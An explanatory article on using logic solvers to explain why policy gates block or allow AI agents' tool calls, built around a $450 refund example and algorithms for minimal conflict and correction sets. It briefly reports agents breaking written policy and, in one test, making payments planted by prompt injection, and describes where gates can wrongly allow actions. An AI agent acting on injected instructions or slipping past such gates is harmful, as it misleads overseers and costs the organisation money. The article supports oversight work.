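# Formal explanations of rule conflicts as an aid to overseeing AI agents

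## What is being explained when a rule blocks or allows an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as writes, for example by looking up orders, issuing refunds, changing bookings or deleting files. Organisations that deploy agents usually have written rules about such actions, and some now use a program to check each action against the rules before it takes effect. When the program blocks an action, people may want to know why. A formal explanation uses logic to identify rules and facts that cannot all hold if the action goes ahead, or changes that would make them compatible. The tools that compute such explanations are older than language models, and engineers have long used them to check circuits and software. Using them to help people oversee agents is newer, and it requires some care about what is being explained.

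### Tool calls and policy gates

A language model only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, and other software carries the request out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, the model responds with a call, the developer's code runs it and sends back the result, and the model carries on from there. A call to refund a customer might look like this:

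`process_refund(order: 12345, amount: 450, payee_account: 7731)`

The software that receives an agent's call often checks only the call's form. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an example from customer-service benchmarks in which an agent cancels a non-refundable reservation. The request is well formed, so the cancellation succeeds without an error. The policy exists only in a document that the model is told to follow, and models follow it unevenly. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a 26-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of the calls that changed anything, 66.3% broke the written policy. The figure was 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation, so much of the violation rate depends on how that one clause is turned into a test.

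A policy gate is a program outside the agent that checks each proposed tool call against rules and blocks or allows it. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the gate intercepts the call, evaluates it against the policy, logs the decision, and then returns an error, asks a person for approval, or runs the tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already sells such a gate, which it released to all its customers in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

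A gate needs facts as well as rules. Some facts are in the agent's call, such as the amount of a refund, but others are not, such as whether a manager has approved it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats the call as untrusted data and takes the remaining facts from the organisation's own database and a log of earlier events, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has already agreed.

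### Satisfiability and solvers

In logic, a conflict is a set of statements that cannot all be true. Take a web form that requires an email address or a phone number. Let *e* stand for "there is an email address" and *p* for "there is a phone number", and write ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not". If the customer has no email address, the situation is

(*e* ∨ *p*) ∧ ¬*e*

This formula is satisfiable, because making *e* false and *p* true makes the whole of it true. If the customer has no phone either, the formula becomes

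(*e* ∨ *p*) ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*p*

and this one is unsatisfiable. There are four ways to give two variables the values true and false, and each of them breaks at least one of the three parts. Any two of the parts are compatible, though. The conflict belongs to the group, which is why "which statement caused it?" may have no single answer.

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a formula true, and a program that does this is called a SAT solver. No known method is fast on every formula, and trying every assignment soon becomes impractical because each new variable doubles the number of assignments. Solvers can still handle formulas from practical work with millions of constraints. They work out the consequences of a partial assignment and abandon it as soon as it leads to a contradiction.

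Rules about money need numbers as well as true and false values. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds numbers and other data types, so a formula can include "amount > 200". In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used a language model, with human guidance, to help translate written tool-use policies into SMT constraints. Their system intercepts each planned tool call, checks it with the solver Z3 and blocks it if it violates the policy.

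### The refund case

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a refund call for an amount of 450, which its gate allows because the sample rule permits refunds below $500. The example here uses the same amount but stricter rules. An agent at an online shop proposes a refund in the circumstances below. The arrow → means "if … then", and *refund* means "the proposed refund goes through".

| | In words | As a constraint |
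|---|---|---|
| F1 | The amount is $450 | amount = 450 |
| F2 | There is no manager approval | ¬approved |
| F3 | The payee account is not on file | ¬on_file |
| F4 | The customer's identity is verified | verified |
| R1 | Refunds over $200 need manager approval | (refund ∧ amount > 200) → approved |
| R2 | Refunds go only to the account on file | refund → on_file |
| R3 | Refunds need verified identity | refund → verified |

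Testing the action means adding an eighth constraint, *refund*, and looking for values that satisfy all eight. No such values exist. F1 puts the amount above $200, so R1 requires *approved* to be true, but F2 makes it false. R2 requires *on_file* to be true, but F3 makes it false. R3 causes no conflict, because F4 supplies what it requires.

Without the eighth constraint, the other seven can be satisfied in only one way, with *refund* false. An if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a refund that does not go through breaks none of the rules. The facts and rules together imply that the refund does not go through, so the gate blocks it.

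This refund breaks two rules separately. A manager's approval would satisfy only R1, and putting the account on file would satisfy only R2. Real agents also make calls with more than one fault. Sankar and colleagues counted 1,702 calls that their gate stopped on τ²-bench. The largest group, 572 calls, lacked authority in some way. It included 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 calls on something that did not belong to the customer. Those two numbers add up to more than 572, so at least 34 calls had both faults.

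A gate hardly needs a solver when every fact is known. Yu and colleagues built a gate that runs simple checks and decides in microseconds. Solvers become useful when some values are left open, for instance when someone asks what would have to change, or whether any call could meet a rule. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes checks that run before rules take effect, including one for conditions that nothing can satisfy.

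A gate can also wrongly allow an action when a value is left open. Suppose the account is in order but nobody has looked up whether a manager approved. F2 is then missing from the table, so a solver can set *approved* to true, and a gate that checked only for contradictions would let the $450 through. For this reason, Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses any call for which a needed fact is missing, and the AWS gate refuses anything that no rule explicitly permits.

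### An action against the rules, and rules against each other

In the refund case, the rules are compatible and the problem is the action. R1 to R3 are all in effect prohibitions, so an agent that pays nobody satisfies all of them, whatever the facts.

Now suppose the shop adds an obligation that customers with verified identity get the refund they ask for (verified → refund). Together with F4, this obligation forces *refund* to be true, while R1 and R2, given the other facts, force it to be false. The facts and rules are therefore unsatisfiable even without the action. The agent breaks a rule whether it pays or refuses, so somebody has to change a rule or decide which one prevails.

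A gate that tests only the proposed action cannot distinguish these situations. It would again block the refund as inconsistent with the rules, and it would also have blocked a proposal to turn the customer down. Running the solver a second time, on the facts and rules alone, shows where the conflict comes from. If the facts and rules are consistent until the action is added, the action causes the conflict. If they are already inconsistent, the problem is in the rules or the facts.

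A related AWS product, which checks the text of a model's answers instead of its tool calls, has separate names for the two results. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, INVALID means that a claim contradicts the rules, and IMPOSSIBLE means that the premises or the rules conflict among themselves. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates IMPOSSIBLE with a policy that says both that all employees get vacation days and that no employees do, and with a question about employees who work negative hours. Someone who sees IMPOSSIBLE therefore still has to find out whether the rules or the input caused it.

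Conflicting rules are usually compatible in most situations and clash in only a few. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) defines two rules of equal authority as inconsistent if there is a feasible situation in which both apply and no behaviour can satisfy both. The definition is limited to rules of equal authority because a ranking of the rules would already settle the conflict.

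Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. They searched for conflicts with a language model and no solver because, in their view, translating the rules into logic loses the differences between *may*, *should* and *must*. People confirmed five of the 13 candidates, but this kind of search can miss conflicts, so there may be more. In one conflict they found, a user asks for explanatory comments to be added to some code and wants only the code in return, but the code has a syntax error. Under one rule the model should leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change, while under another, code meant for use should run.

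Gates have a practical version of the same problem. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from a policy, and it turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. A gate enforces such a rule as written, so no customer can get past authentication. The rule is not a logical contradiction, however, because an agent that does nothing still complies with it.

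### The gate's decision and the agent's choice

When a gate blocks a refund, we can ask why the gate blocked it and why the agent proposed it. The gate is a deterministic program, so the rules and facts fully explain its decision, but they may have played no part in the agent's choice. A model can propose paying an unknown account because it never looked the account up, because it misread the policy, because the customer was insistent, or because a document it retrieved contained an attacker's instruction. The gate's record would be identical in all four cases. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee "concerns the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning".

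Sometimes the agent could not have known a fact that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) isolates cases in which such a fact, like how sensitive a file is or who its audience may be, appears nowhere in what the tools have returned to the agent. F3 could be one of these facts. If so, an explanation that cites F3 would be correct about why the gate blocked the action, but an overseer would be wrong to infer from it that the agent had ignored the account record.

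The same gap exists when the gate allows an action. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on simulated banking tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made the planted payment to a payee already in the account's history, which the policy permits. "Allowed, because the payee is known" is a correct explanation of the gate's decision, but it omits the fact that an attacker planted the instruction to pay.

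*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good that doesn't necessarily describe how it was made. Rules and facts explain what the gate did, but at best they justify a permitted action without explaining why the agent proposed it.

### What an overseer needs the account for

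An overseer is a person who approves, reviews or audits an agent's actions, or who maintains its rules. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of explanation in logic-based AI, starts from the recipient's question, "What will I do with the explanation?" For a policy gate, that question has at least four answers.

- Approving or refusing an exception. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gate that can allow, block or send a lawful but consequential action to a person for review. A manager who finds the refund in such a queue needs to know that approval takes care of R1 and does nothing about the account.
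- Finding a faulty rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule-based gate, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception still leads to a wrong decision. Many faults enter during formalisation, the translation of rules from ordinary language into logic. Yu and colleagues replayed one extracted rule against recorded conversations and found that, for one tool, it would have refused 95.9% of the calls in conversations where the agent had done its task correctly. Whoever maintains the rules needs to see which one did the blocking, in its original wording and in its logical form.
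- Correcting a wrong fact. The customer may have changed banks last week, and the database may be out of date. Then R2 is fine and F3 is false, and the overseer needs to know which facts the decision rested on and where they came from.
- Auditing afterwards. The gate in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* logs every decision whether or not the action proceeds. An auditor needs the rules and facts as they stood at the time, and needs them for allowed actions too, since few customers complain about a refund they received.

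These tasks lead to different questions. Čyras and colleagues distinguish between asking why an outcome occurred, why another did not occur or what would happen with different information, and how to change the system to get a better outcome. An auditor mostly needs to know why an action was blocked or allowed. A manager weighing an exception needs to know whether different information would change the outcome, and the person who maintains the rules needs to know how to change them to improve it.

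The form of the answer also matters. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and found that the explanations people give each other are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A good answer cites a difference between the two.

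Someone who asks "Why did the gate block this refund?" may want to know why the gate blocked the refund rather than paying it. The missing approval and the unknown account are then both part of the answer. They may instead want to know why the gate blocked this refund when yesterday's refund of $150 went through without any approval. Both refunds lacked approval, so only the amount and the account explain the difference. F4, the verified identity, belongs in neither answer, although a full record of the decision would include it.

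Miller also found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event, and usually select one or two causes. One story of a fatal car accident is only a few paragraphs long but has a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes, and people leave out nearly all of them when they explain the accident. People favour abnormal causes. Faulty seals are a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both. People also find explanations with fewer causes more believable. A blocked refund is a failed action, and one study in the survey found that people preferred a single cause to a combination when explaining failed actions.

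Most of this evidence concerns everyday explanation, and it covers what people ask for and find satisfying, not what helps them decide correctly. Miller notes that a system meant to win trust might do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation, which would be bad for oversight. Some philosophers in the survey also deny that every why-question has a foil, and hold that people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about. An auditor may well be asking this kind of question, which needs a long answer.

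In the refund case, a preference for short answers can go wrong. The obvious single cause is the missing approval, and a manager who reads only that may well approve the refund. Then either the gate blocks it again because of the account or, if approval overrides the gate altogether, $450 goes to an account that nobody has checked.

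## How does a solver find the rules and facts behind a block?

A solver's basic answer about the blocked refund is "unsatisfiable". That is enough for the gate to refuse the refund, but a manager needs to know which rules and facts are responsible. Solvers can list them, but the first list may be longer than necessary and may cover only one of several reasons for the block.

### Cores and minimal cores

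An unsatisfiable core is any subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together. In the refund case, we want to explain why this refund cannot go through, so the constraint *refund* always stays and the other seven are candidates for the core. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014), in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, use the standard terms "hard" for a constraint that has to stay and "soft" for one that a solver may drop. All seven soft constraints together form a core. So do F1, F2, F3, R1 and R2, although a smaller subset of these five would still conflict with *refund*.

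A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a core that stops being one if it loses any member. The refund case has exactly two:

- {F1, F2, R1}: the amount is $450, there is no approval, and refunds over $200 need approval.
- {F3, R2}: the account is not on file, and refunds go only to the account on file.

F4 and R3 are in neither. The two sets also differ in size, so a minimal core need not be the smallest one.

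The explanation depends on which constraints are hard. If the shop trusts its database and makes all four facts hard, the MUSes shrink to {R1} and {R2}. This list is convenient for someone who maintains the rules, but useless to someone who suspects that the account record is out of date.

To get a core, a program gives each soft constraint a label, which is a new true-or-false variable. Instead of R2, the solver receives

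*label_R2* → (*refund* → *on_file*)

If the label is false, R2 has no effect. The solver runs assuming that all the labels are true. Suppose it derives *on_file* from *refund* and R2, and this contradicts F3. It traces the contradiction to the labels it relied on, those of F3 and R2, and reports them. To run the solver again without a particular constraint, the program just stops assuming that constraint's label.

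Labels can slow a solver down on hard problems. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell (2026) measured this in *WhyUnsat* with CaDiCaL, a widely used SAT solver. Labels raised its average time from 84 to 172 seconds on project schedules and from 43 to 225 seconds on timetables. Their tool uses a proof log instead. The solver records the steps of its refutation, the argument that leads to a contradiction, and a second program works backwards through them and discards everything the contradiction did not depend on. The remaining input is a core. Writing the log slowed the solver by less than 2% on average.

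Neither method guarantees a minimal core. The solver stops at the first refutation it finds, which may use a rule that is unnecessary in a shorter argument.

A core can also be too large because one written rule often becomes several logical clauses. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues give an abstract example, which could look like this at the shop. Rule A says that a refund without approval must be small and must go to the account on file. In logic, it has two clauses:

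(*approved* ∨ *small*) ∧ (*approved* ∨ *on_file*)

According to record B, there is no approval and the account is not on file. According to record C, the refund is not small. A solver may find that the refund is neither approved nor small, and report A, B and C. That refutation fails if any of its clauses is removed. But A and B already conflict without C, because the refund is neither approved nor going to an account on file. Only a further test without C would show this.

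### Testing one constraint at a time

The deletion algorithm runs such a test on each constraint in a core in turn. It leaves out the constraint and calls the solver on the rest. If the rest still conflict, the constraint is unnecessary and the algorithm removes it permanently. If the rest are satisfiable, the algorithm puts the constraint back.

Here are two runs on the refund case with *refund* treated as hard, one going through the list from F1 to R3 and the other in reverse.

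| Solver call | F1 to R3: leave out | Rest still conflict? | R3 to F1: leave out | Rest still conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | yes, drop F1 | R3 | yes, drop R3 |
| 2 | F2 | yes, drop F2 | R2 | yes, drop R2 |
| 3 | F3 | no, keep F3 | R1 | no, keep R1 |
| 4 | F4 | yes, drop F4 | F4 | yes, drop F4 |
| 5 | R1 | yes, drop R1 | F3 | yes, drop F3 |
| 6 | R2 | no, keep R2 | F2 | no, keep F2 |
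| 7 | R3 | yes, drop R3 | F1 | no, keep F1 |
| Result | {F3, R2} | | {F1, F2, R1} | |

Each run takes seven calls, one per constraint, on top of the original call that showed the conflict.

One pass is enough because unsatisfiability is monotone, which means that a satisfiable set stays satisfiable when constraints are removed. In the forward run, the algorithm kept F3 because the other remaining constraints were satisfiable without it. Later steps only remove constraints, so F3 stays necessary. Marques-Silva and Janota show that many other problems in logic can also be reduced to finding a minimal set with a monotone property, so the same algorithms apply to them.

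A dropped constraint has to stay out of the later tests. If we put each one back before leaving out the next, the other six would conflict every time, because the refund breaks two rules separately, and we might wrongly conclude that no constraint matters.

Both results are correct and minimal, but a manager can't tell from either one that the other exists. Which one the manager sees depends only on the order of the list. Moving F3 to the top would be enough to change the forward run's answer from the account to the missing approval. A manager who sees only {F3, R2} may have the account verified and added, but the missing approval would still block the refund.

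The order can also distort statistics. If the gate always tests the constraints from F1 to R3 and logs one core, it records every refund with both faults as an account problem. An auditor who counted the log entries would underestimate how often agents attempt large refunds without approval.

Industrial problems show the same effect on a larger scale. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues gave three tools the same 20 unsolvable event-planning problems. WhyUnsat found a minimal core of three constraints for 18 of them. An older tool, MUSer2, also returned a minimal core every time, but its cores had between 11 and 24 constraints. The difference surprised the researchers so much that they checked all the results independently. The problems had at least two unrelated reasons for being impossible, one short and one long, and MUSer2 always found a long one.

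Checking whether a reported MUS is the only one takes fairly little computation. The solver runs on the full list with one member of the MUS left out, and this is repeated for each other member. If any run still finds a conflict, there is another reason. For {F3, R2}, one run is enough, because the refund is still impossible without F3. A gate could therefore add "this is not the only reason" to its message without working out what the other reasons are.

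### QuickXplain

The deletion algorithm calls the solver once for every constraint, which is wasteful when a conflict involves only three of a thousand constraints. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, tests groups of constraints and can discard a whole group with one call. Rodler (2020) reports in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* that even professors who specialise in algorithms usually have to write out an example before they understand it, and supplies the proof of correctness that had been missing for 16 years.

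On the refund case, with the list in the order F1 to R3, it goes as follows. *Refund* is present in every test.

1. Test the four facts without any rules. They are satisfiable, so at least one rule matters.
2. Add R1 and R2. This produces a conflict, so R3 is unnecessary.
3. Take R2 out again. The conflict remains, so R2 is unnecessary too. The facts were satisfiable without rules, so R1 must stay.
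4. Test R1 without any facts. It is satisfiable, so some of the facts matter.
5. Add F1 and F2. This produces a conflict, so F3 and F4 both go.
6. Test R1 with F1 only. It is satisfiable, so F2 must stay.
7. Test R1 with F2 only. It is satisfiable, so F1 must stay.

The result is {F1, F2, R1}, whereas the deletion algorithm found {F3, R2} from the same list. The deletion algorithm tries to remove the early constraints, while QuickXplain keeps them and tries to remove the later ones. Junker designed it this way so that users could put the constraints they cared about most at the top. A shop could, for instance, start its list with the rules whose violation would cost it the most.

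QuickXplain saves nothing on so short a list. It took seven calls here, and in Rodler's own example with eight constraints it takes nine, one more than deletion would. For a list of *n* constraints and a minimal core of size *k*, Junker's upper bound is roughly

2*k* · log₂(*n*/*k*) + 2*k*

calls. With 1,000 constraints and a core of three, that is about 56 calls, against 1,000 for deletion. If half of the 1,000 constraints belong to the core, the bound is 2,000, and deletion is the safer choice. Explanations for people had better be short anyway, and short cores are where QuickXplain does well.

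### Finding every reason

To list all the MUSes, a program has to track which subsets it has already dealt with. Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2018), in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, describe the usual method, which again exploits monotonicity. If a subset conflicts, so does every larger set that contains it, and if a subset is satisfiable, so is every subset of it. One solver call can therefore settle many subsets.

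The seven constraints of the refund case have 128 subsets. The program starts with the full list, finds a conflict, and shrinks it with the deletion algorithm to {F3, R2}. It can now ignore every subset that contains both F3 and R2. Next it picks the largest subset it can find among those that are left, for example everything except F3. That conflicts as well, and shrinks to {F1, F2, R1}. The largest subsets still undecided now lack one member of each MUS. There are six of them, all satisfiable, and they cover everything that remains. The program has settled all 128 subsets with 21 solver calls, and it knows that there are exactly two reasons for the block. (The six pairs that it left out at the end are minimal correction subsets, each of which would remove the conflict.)

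The program keeps track of subsets with a second formula, because a list would soon be too long. This formula has one variable per constraint, and each of its solutions is a subset that the program has not yet settled. After finding {F3, R2}, the program adds a clause that rules out any subset containing both.

Bendík and colleagues improve the search by looking for the next conflict inside a subset of the last one, because small conflicts take less work to shrink. Their algorithm reports each MUS as soon as it finds it, so a user can stop it at any time and keep the results so far. More recently, *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) uses answer-set solvers, which come from logic programming and have built-in methods for finding minimal sets. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) uses a neural network to find MUSes faster.

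A faster solver can't shorten the full list, because the number of MUSes can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, even under an ordinary policy. Suppose that a refund needs a case number, a case number needs a signed form, and so on through ten steps, and the last requirement isn't met. If each step appears in both the staff handbook and the refund policy, there are 20 rules and one fact. Each MUS contains only one of the two copies of each step, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, MUSes, all describing the same problem. With 20 steps there would be more than a million. An overseer would be much better off with one MUS and a note that the rules are duplicates.

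### The smallest or cheapest core

If people will read only one core, it makes sense to look for a good one. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest core, or the one with the lowest total weight when some constraints are weighted more heavily than others. CSPs are constraint satisfaction problems, a broad class that includes puzzles and timetables.

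A core cannot lie entirely inside a satisfiable subset, so for any satisfiable subset that includes *refund*, every core must contain at least one of the constraints left out. The algorithm collects several of these groups of left-out constraints. A set that shares a member with every group is called a hitting set, and the algorithm looks for the one with the lowest total weight. If that set is satisfiable, the algorithm enlarges it as far as it can, and the constraints still left out become a new group. If the set conflicts, it is a core. No core has a lower weight, because every core is a hitting set and this is the hitting set with the lowest weight.

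Here is one possible run on the refund case, with every constraint costing 1.

| Round | Cheapest hitting set | Conflict? | Left out after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | no | F1, F3 |
| 2 | F3 | no | F1, R2 |
| 3 | F1 | no | F2, F3 |
| 4 | F3, R2 | yes | |

In the fourth round, no single constraint hits all three groups, so two is the minimum. Some other pairs, such as F1 and F2, would also have hit all three, but choosing one of those would have meant more rounds. Enlarging the sets is important because it makes the groups smaller, and smaller groups narrow the search more. Gamba and colleagues show a run on seven clauses that takes 12 rounds without enlargement. Even with enlargement, about 90% of the time in their preliminary tests went on the search for hitting sets.

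An organisation can use the costs to define a good explanation. In the refund case, {F3, R2} costs 2 and {F1, F2, R1} costs 3. If managers can grant approvals but cannot change account records, the shop might give F3 a cost of 3. Then {F3, R2} costs 4, and the solver prefers {F1, F2, R1}, the missing approval. That explanation is more useful to the manager, but it leaves out the account, so the manager still needs to be told that there is another reason.

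The smallest explanation is not always the easiest to follow either. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) show two explanations of one Sudoku digit. One uses four known digits and three rules. The other uses eight digits and one rule, and they consider it easier to understand even though it is larger. They used people's choices between pairs of Sudoku explanations to learn how to score them, and 30 participants then mostly preferred the explanations selected by this score to the smallest ones.

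### How hard these problems are

Computer scientists classify these tasks by how hard they are in the worst case. Satisfiability is in the class NP, which means a computer can check a solution quickly, even though finding one may take very long. Recognising an MUS requires confirming that the whole set conflicts and that removing any one constraint makes it satisfiable. This problem is complete for the class D^P, which combines a satisfiability question with an unsatisfiability question. Finding an MUS is not much harder in practice, since deletion needs at most one solver call per constraint.

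Finding the smallest core is considerably harder. Gamba and colleagues note that deciding whether a core of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even a correct guess is hard to check, because confirming that a set conflicts means ruling out every possible assignment. Most researchers believe that such problems are harder than anything in NP.

For a gate with a few dozen rules, none of this is likely to matter. If it also has 20 facts, deletion takes perhaps 50 solver calls on tiny formulas, and listing every MUS will usually be feasible too. The main danger is duplicate rules, which someone can remove beforehand.

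With thousands of rules, the difficulty of finding every conflict depends largely on whether the gate has all the facts. If it has every fact the rules refer to, each rule is either true or false for the proposed action. When those facts are treated as hard, each broken rule is an MUS by itself, so the gate can find them all in one pass through the rules. The worst cases arise when values are open, when rules depend on each other through intermediate conditions (such as a definition of "eligible customer" that refers to further definitions), or when someone checks thousands of rules for conflicts with each other before any agent has proposed an action. In these cases the program may not be able to produce a complete list, and it should report whether it finished or ran out of time.

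### How fast current tools are

WhyUnsat is for large industrial problems of this kind. It runs an ordinary SAT solver with a proof log and trims the log to a small set of clauses. It then shows the user a first list of the high-level constraints those clauses came from. Finally, it runs the deletion algorithm on this list, with many processors testing different constraints at once. When one processor finds that a constraint is unnecessary, the program removes it from the other processors' tests and restarts them, because two constraints may each be unnecessary only as long as the other one stays. *A Scalable Algorithm for Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* (Dershowitz, Hanna and Nadel, 2006) already combined a core from a refutation with a test of each remaining clause.

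One of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues' examples is a project with 200 tasks and six machines, which becomes a formula with about 1.5 million clauses. The solver takes about six seconds to find that no schedule exists. WhyUnsat shows an explanation after 6.2 seconds and proves it minimal 2.3 seconds later. The explanation has eight constraints. Four tasks can run only on machines 3 and 6, their time windows are too tight, and one of them has to finish before another starts. The older tools MUSer2 and HaifaHLMUC produced nothing on this problem in an hour.

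The table gives average times in seconds over 20 problems of each type, with a 10-minute limit. The number before the slash is the time taken to find the first list, and the number after it is the time taken to find a minimal one.

| Problems | WhyUnsat | MUSer2 | HaifaHLMUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project scheduling | 22.6 / 40.4 | 125.5 / 187.3 | no useful result |
| Timetabling | 7.5 / 9.2 | 209.1 / 307 | 91.6 / 134.5 |
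| Event planning | 3.5 / 46.7 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 1.1 / over the limit |

WhyUnsat ran on 16 processor cores, which helps with the final stage. MUSer2 was faster on event planning, but its explanations there were long. WhyUnsat's first list was already minimal for 13 of the 20 timetables. On event planning, its first list had between 15 and 26 constraints, most of them unnecessary, so a user who stopped at that list would have got a much worse explanation.

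None of these problems is a policy gate, so the results may not carry over. In scheduling, one constraint can produce more than 100,000 clauses, while a rule like R2 is a single clause. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues say that the older tools are better for circuits, which consist of thousands of very small constraints. A large rule base resembles a circuit in that respect, though its conflicts are hopefully shorter. Still, the times suggest that explaining a block would rarely delay a human reviewer, even if the rules were far more complicated than a shop's.

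### Breaking a large core into steps

A minimal core shows which constraints conflict, but it can still be too long for a reader to understand how they conflict. WhyUnsat's minimal cores for the timetables had between 15 and 59 constraints.

A step-wise explanation presents the conflict as a series of small inferences. Each step combines a few of the original constraints with facts from earlier steps, and derives a new fact. The last step derives a contradiction. For {F1, F2, R1}, it would go like this:

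1. The refund is for $450, which is over $200, so by R1 it needs a manager's approval.
2. There is no manager's approval, which contradicts step 1.

The methods for finding cores also find the steps. To explain why *approved* has to be true, a program adds ¬*approved* to the constraints and looks for a minimal core. Everything in that core except ¬*approved*, in this case *refund*, F1 and R1, is the reason for the step.

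Repeating this for every possible step takes a long time. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, start from the solver's proof log instead. The log is already a series of small steps, but they are written for a machine to check. Some may use helper variables that mean nothing to the user, and many produce long either-or statements. Their program removes those steps and passes their reasons on to the later steps that used them. It also replaces the solver's internal constraints with the ones the user wrote, and can then minimise the reasons for each step. A gate would need the same kind of translation, since the solver may have split one sentence of the refund policy into several clauses.

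They tested this on 100 unsolvable Sudokus, 100 impossible factory schedules, and 102 small models with a deliberate mistake in each, such as a reversed comparison. Without the final minimisation, their method was about 100 times faster than the best earlier one on the Sudokus and schedules. Even their slowest version was at least 10 times faster on all three sets. The earlier method ran out of memory or took more than an hour on 29 of the 102 faulty models.

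The faster methods give somewhat worse explanations. The figures below are averages for the Sudokus, and the last column shows the number of the user's constraints in the hardest step.

| Method | Steps | Constraints in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Proof log, trimmed only | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Proof log, with reasons minimised over all constraints | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| Earlier method | 37.2 | 1.2 |

Explanations were much shorter for the faulty models, which are closer to a policy with a faulty rule. The proof-log method with minimised reasons averaged 8.6 steps, and the earlier method averaged 7.3. A person could check an explanation of that length against the written rules step by step.

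## What is the smallest change that would remove the conflict?

The manager can learn from a minimal core why the gate blocked the refund. To get the refund through, somebody has to end every conflict, and one core may cover only one of them. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of constraints whose removal ends every conflict, where removing only some of them would leave at least one conflict in place.

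### The six corrections of the refund case

With *refund* hard and the other seven constraints soft, there are six MCSes.

| Remove | What this could mean at the shop |
|---|---|
| F2, F3 | A manager approves, and the account goes on file |
| F1, F3 | The customer accepts $200 or less, and the account goes on file |
| F2, R2 | A manager approves, and the shop waives the account rule |
| F1, R2 | The customer accepts $200 or less, and the shop waives the account rule |
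| R1, F3 | The shop waives the approval rule, and the account goes on file |
| R1, R2 | The shop waives both rules |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the solver only removes constraints. Without F2, it can set *approved* to true, which at the shop means a manager approves. Without F1, any amount up to $200 resolves the conflict, and the solver may well pick zero unless another constraint excludes it. Removing R1 deletes the rule altogether, while a shop would more likely waive it once or add an exception.

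Most managers can't rewrite the refund policy. If the rules are hard and only the facts may change, two MCSes remain, {F1, F3} and {F2, F3}. Both contain F3, so this refund cannot go through unless the account goes on file. If the gate reports only the missing approval, an employee who gets one will see the gate block the refund a second time. A message with both members of {F2, F3} would prevent this. (An MCS made up only of facts is much like a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of facts that, if changed, could reverse the decision.)

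### Hitting-set duality

Each of the six (3 × 2) pairs has one member from {F1, F2, R1} and one from {F3, R2}. In general, the MCSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes, which are the sets that share a member with every MUS and have no unnecessary members. Likewise, the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes.

The idea comes from the diagnosis of faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved that the possible diagnoses of a fault are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts between how the parts should work and what was observed. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, state that MCSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes, and vice versa. They credit Reiter with presenting this duality first and cite later work by Liffiton, Sakallah and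 others.

If someone removes a set of constraints that includes no member of some MUS, that MUS is still intact, so there is still a conflict. If the set includes at least one member of every MUS, no MUS is left, and there can't be a conflict because the deletion algorithm can shrink any conflicting set to an MUS. A removal therefore ends every conflict exactly when it is a hitting set of the MUSes, and the minimal removals are the minimal hitting sets.

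Likewise, the MUSes are the minimal sets that share a member with every MCS. Adding constraints to a satisfiable set until no more fit leaves out an MCS that shares no member with the original set. Conversely, any set that shares no member with some MCS is satisfiable, because it is part of what remains after removing that MCS. The conflicting sets are therefore the ones that share a member with every MCS. In the refund case, F3 is in only three of the six pairs, but each pair contains F3 or R2.

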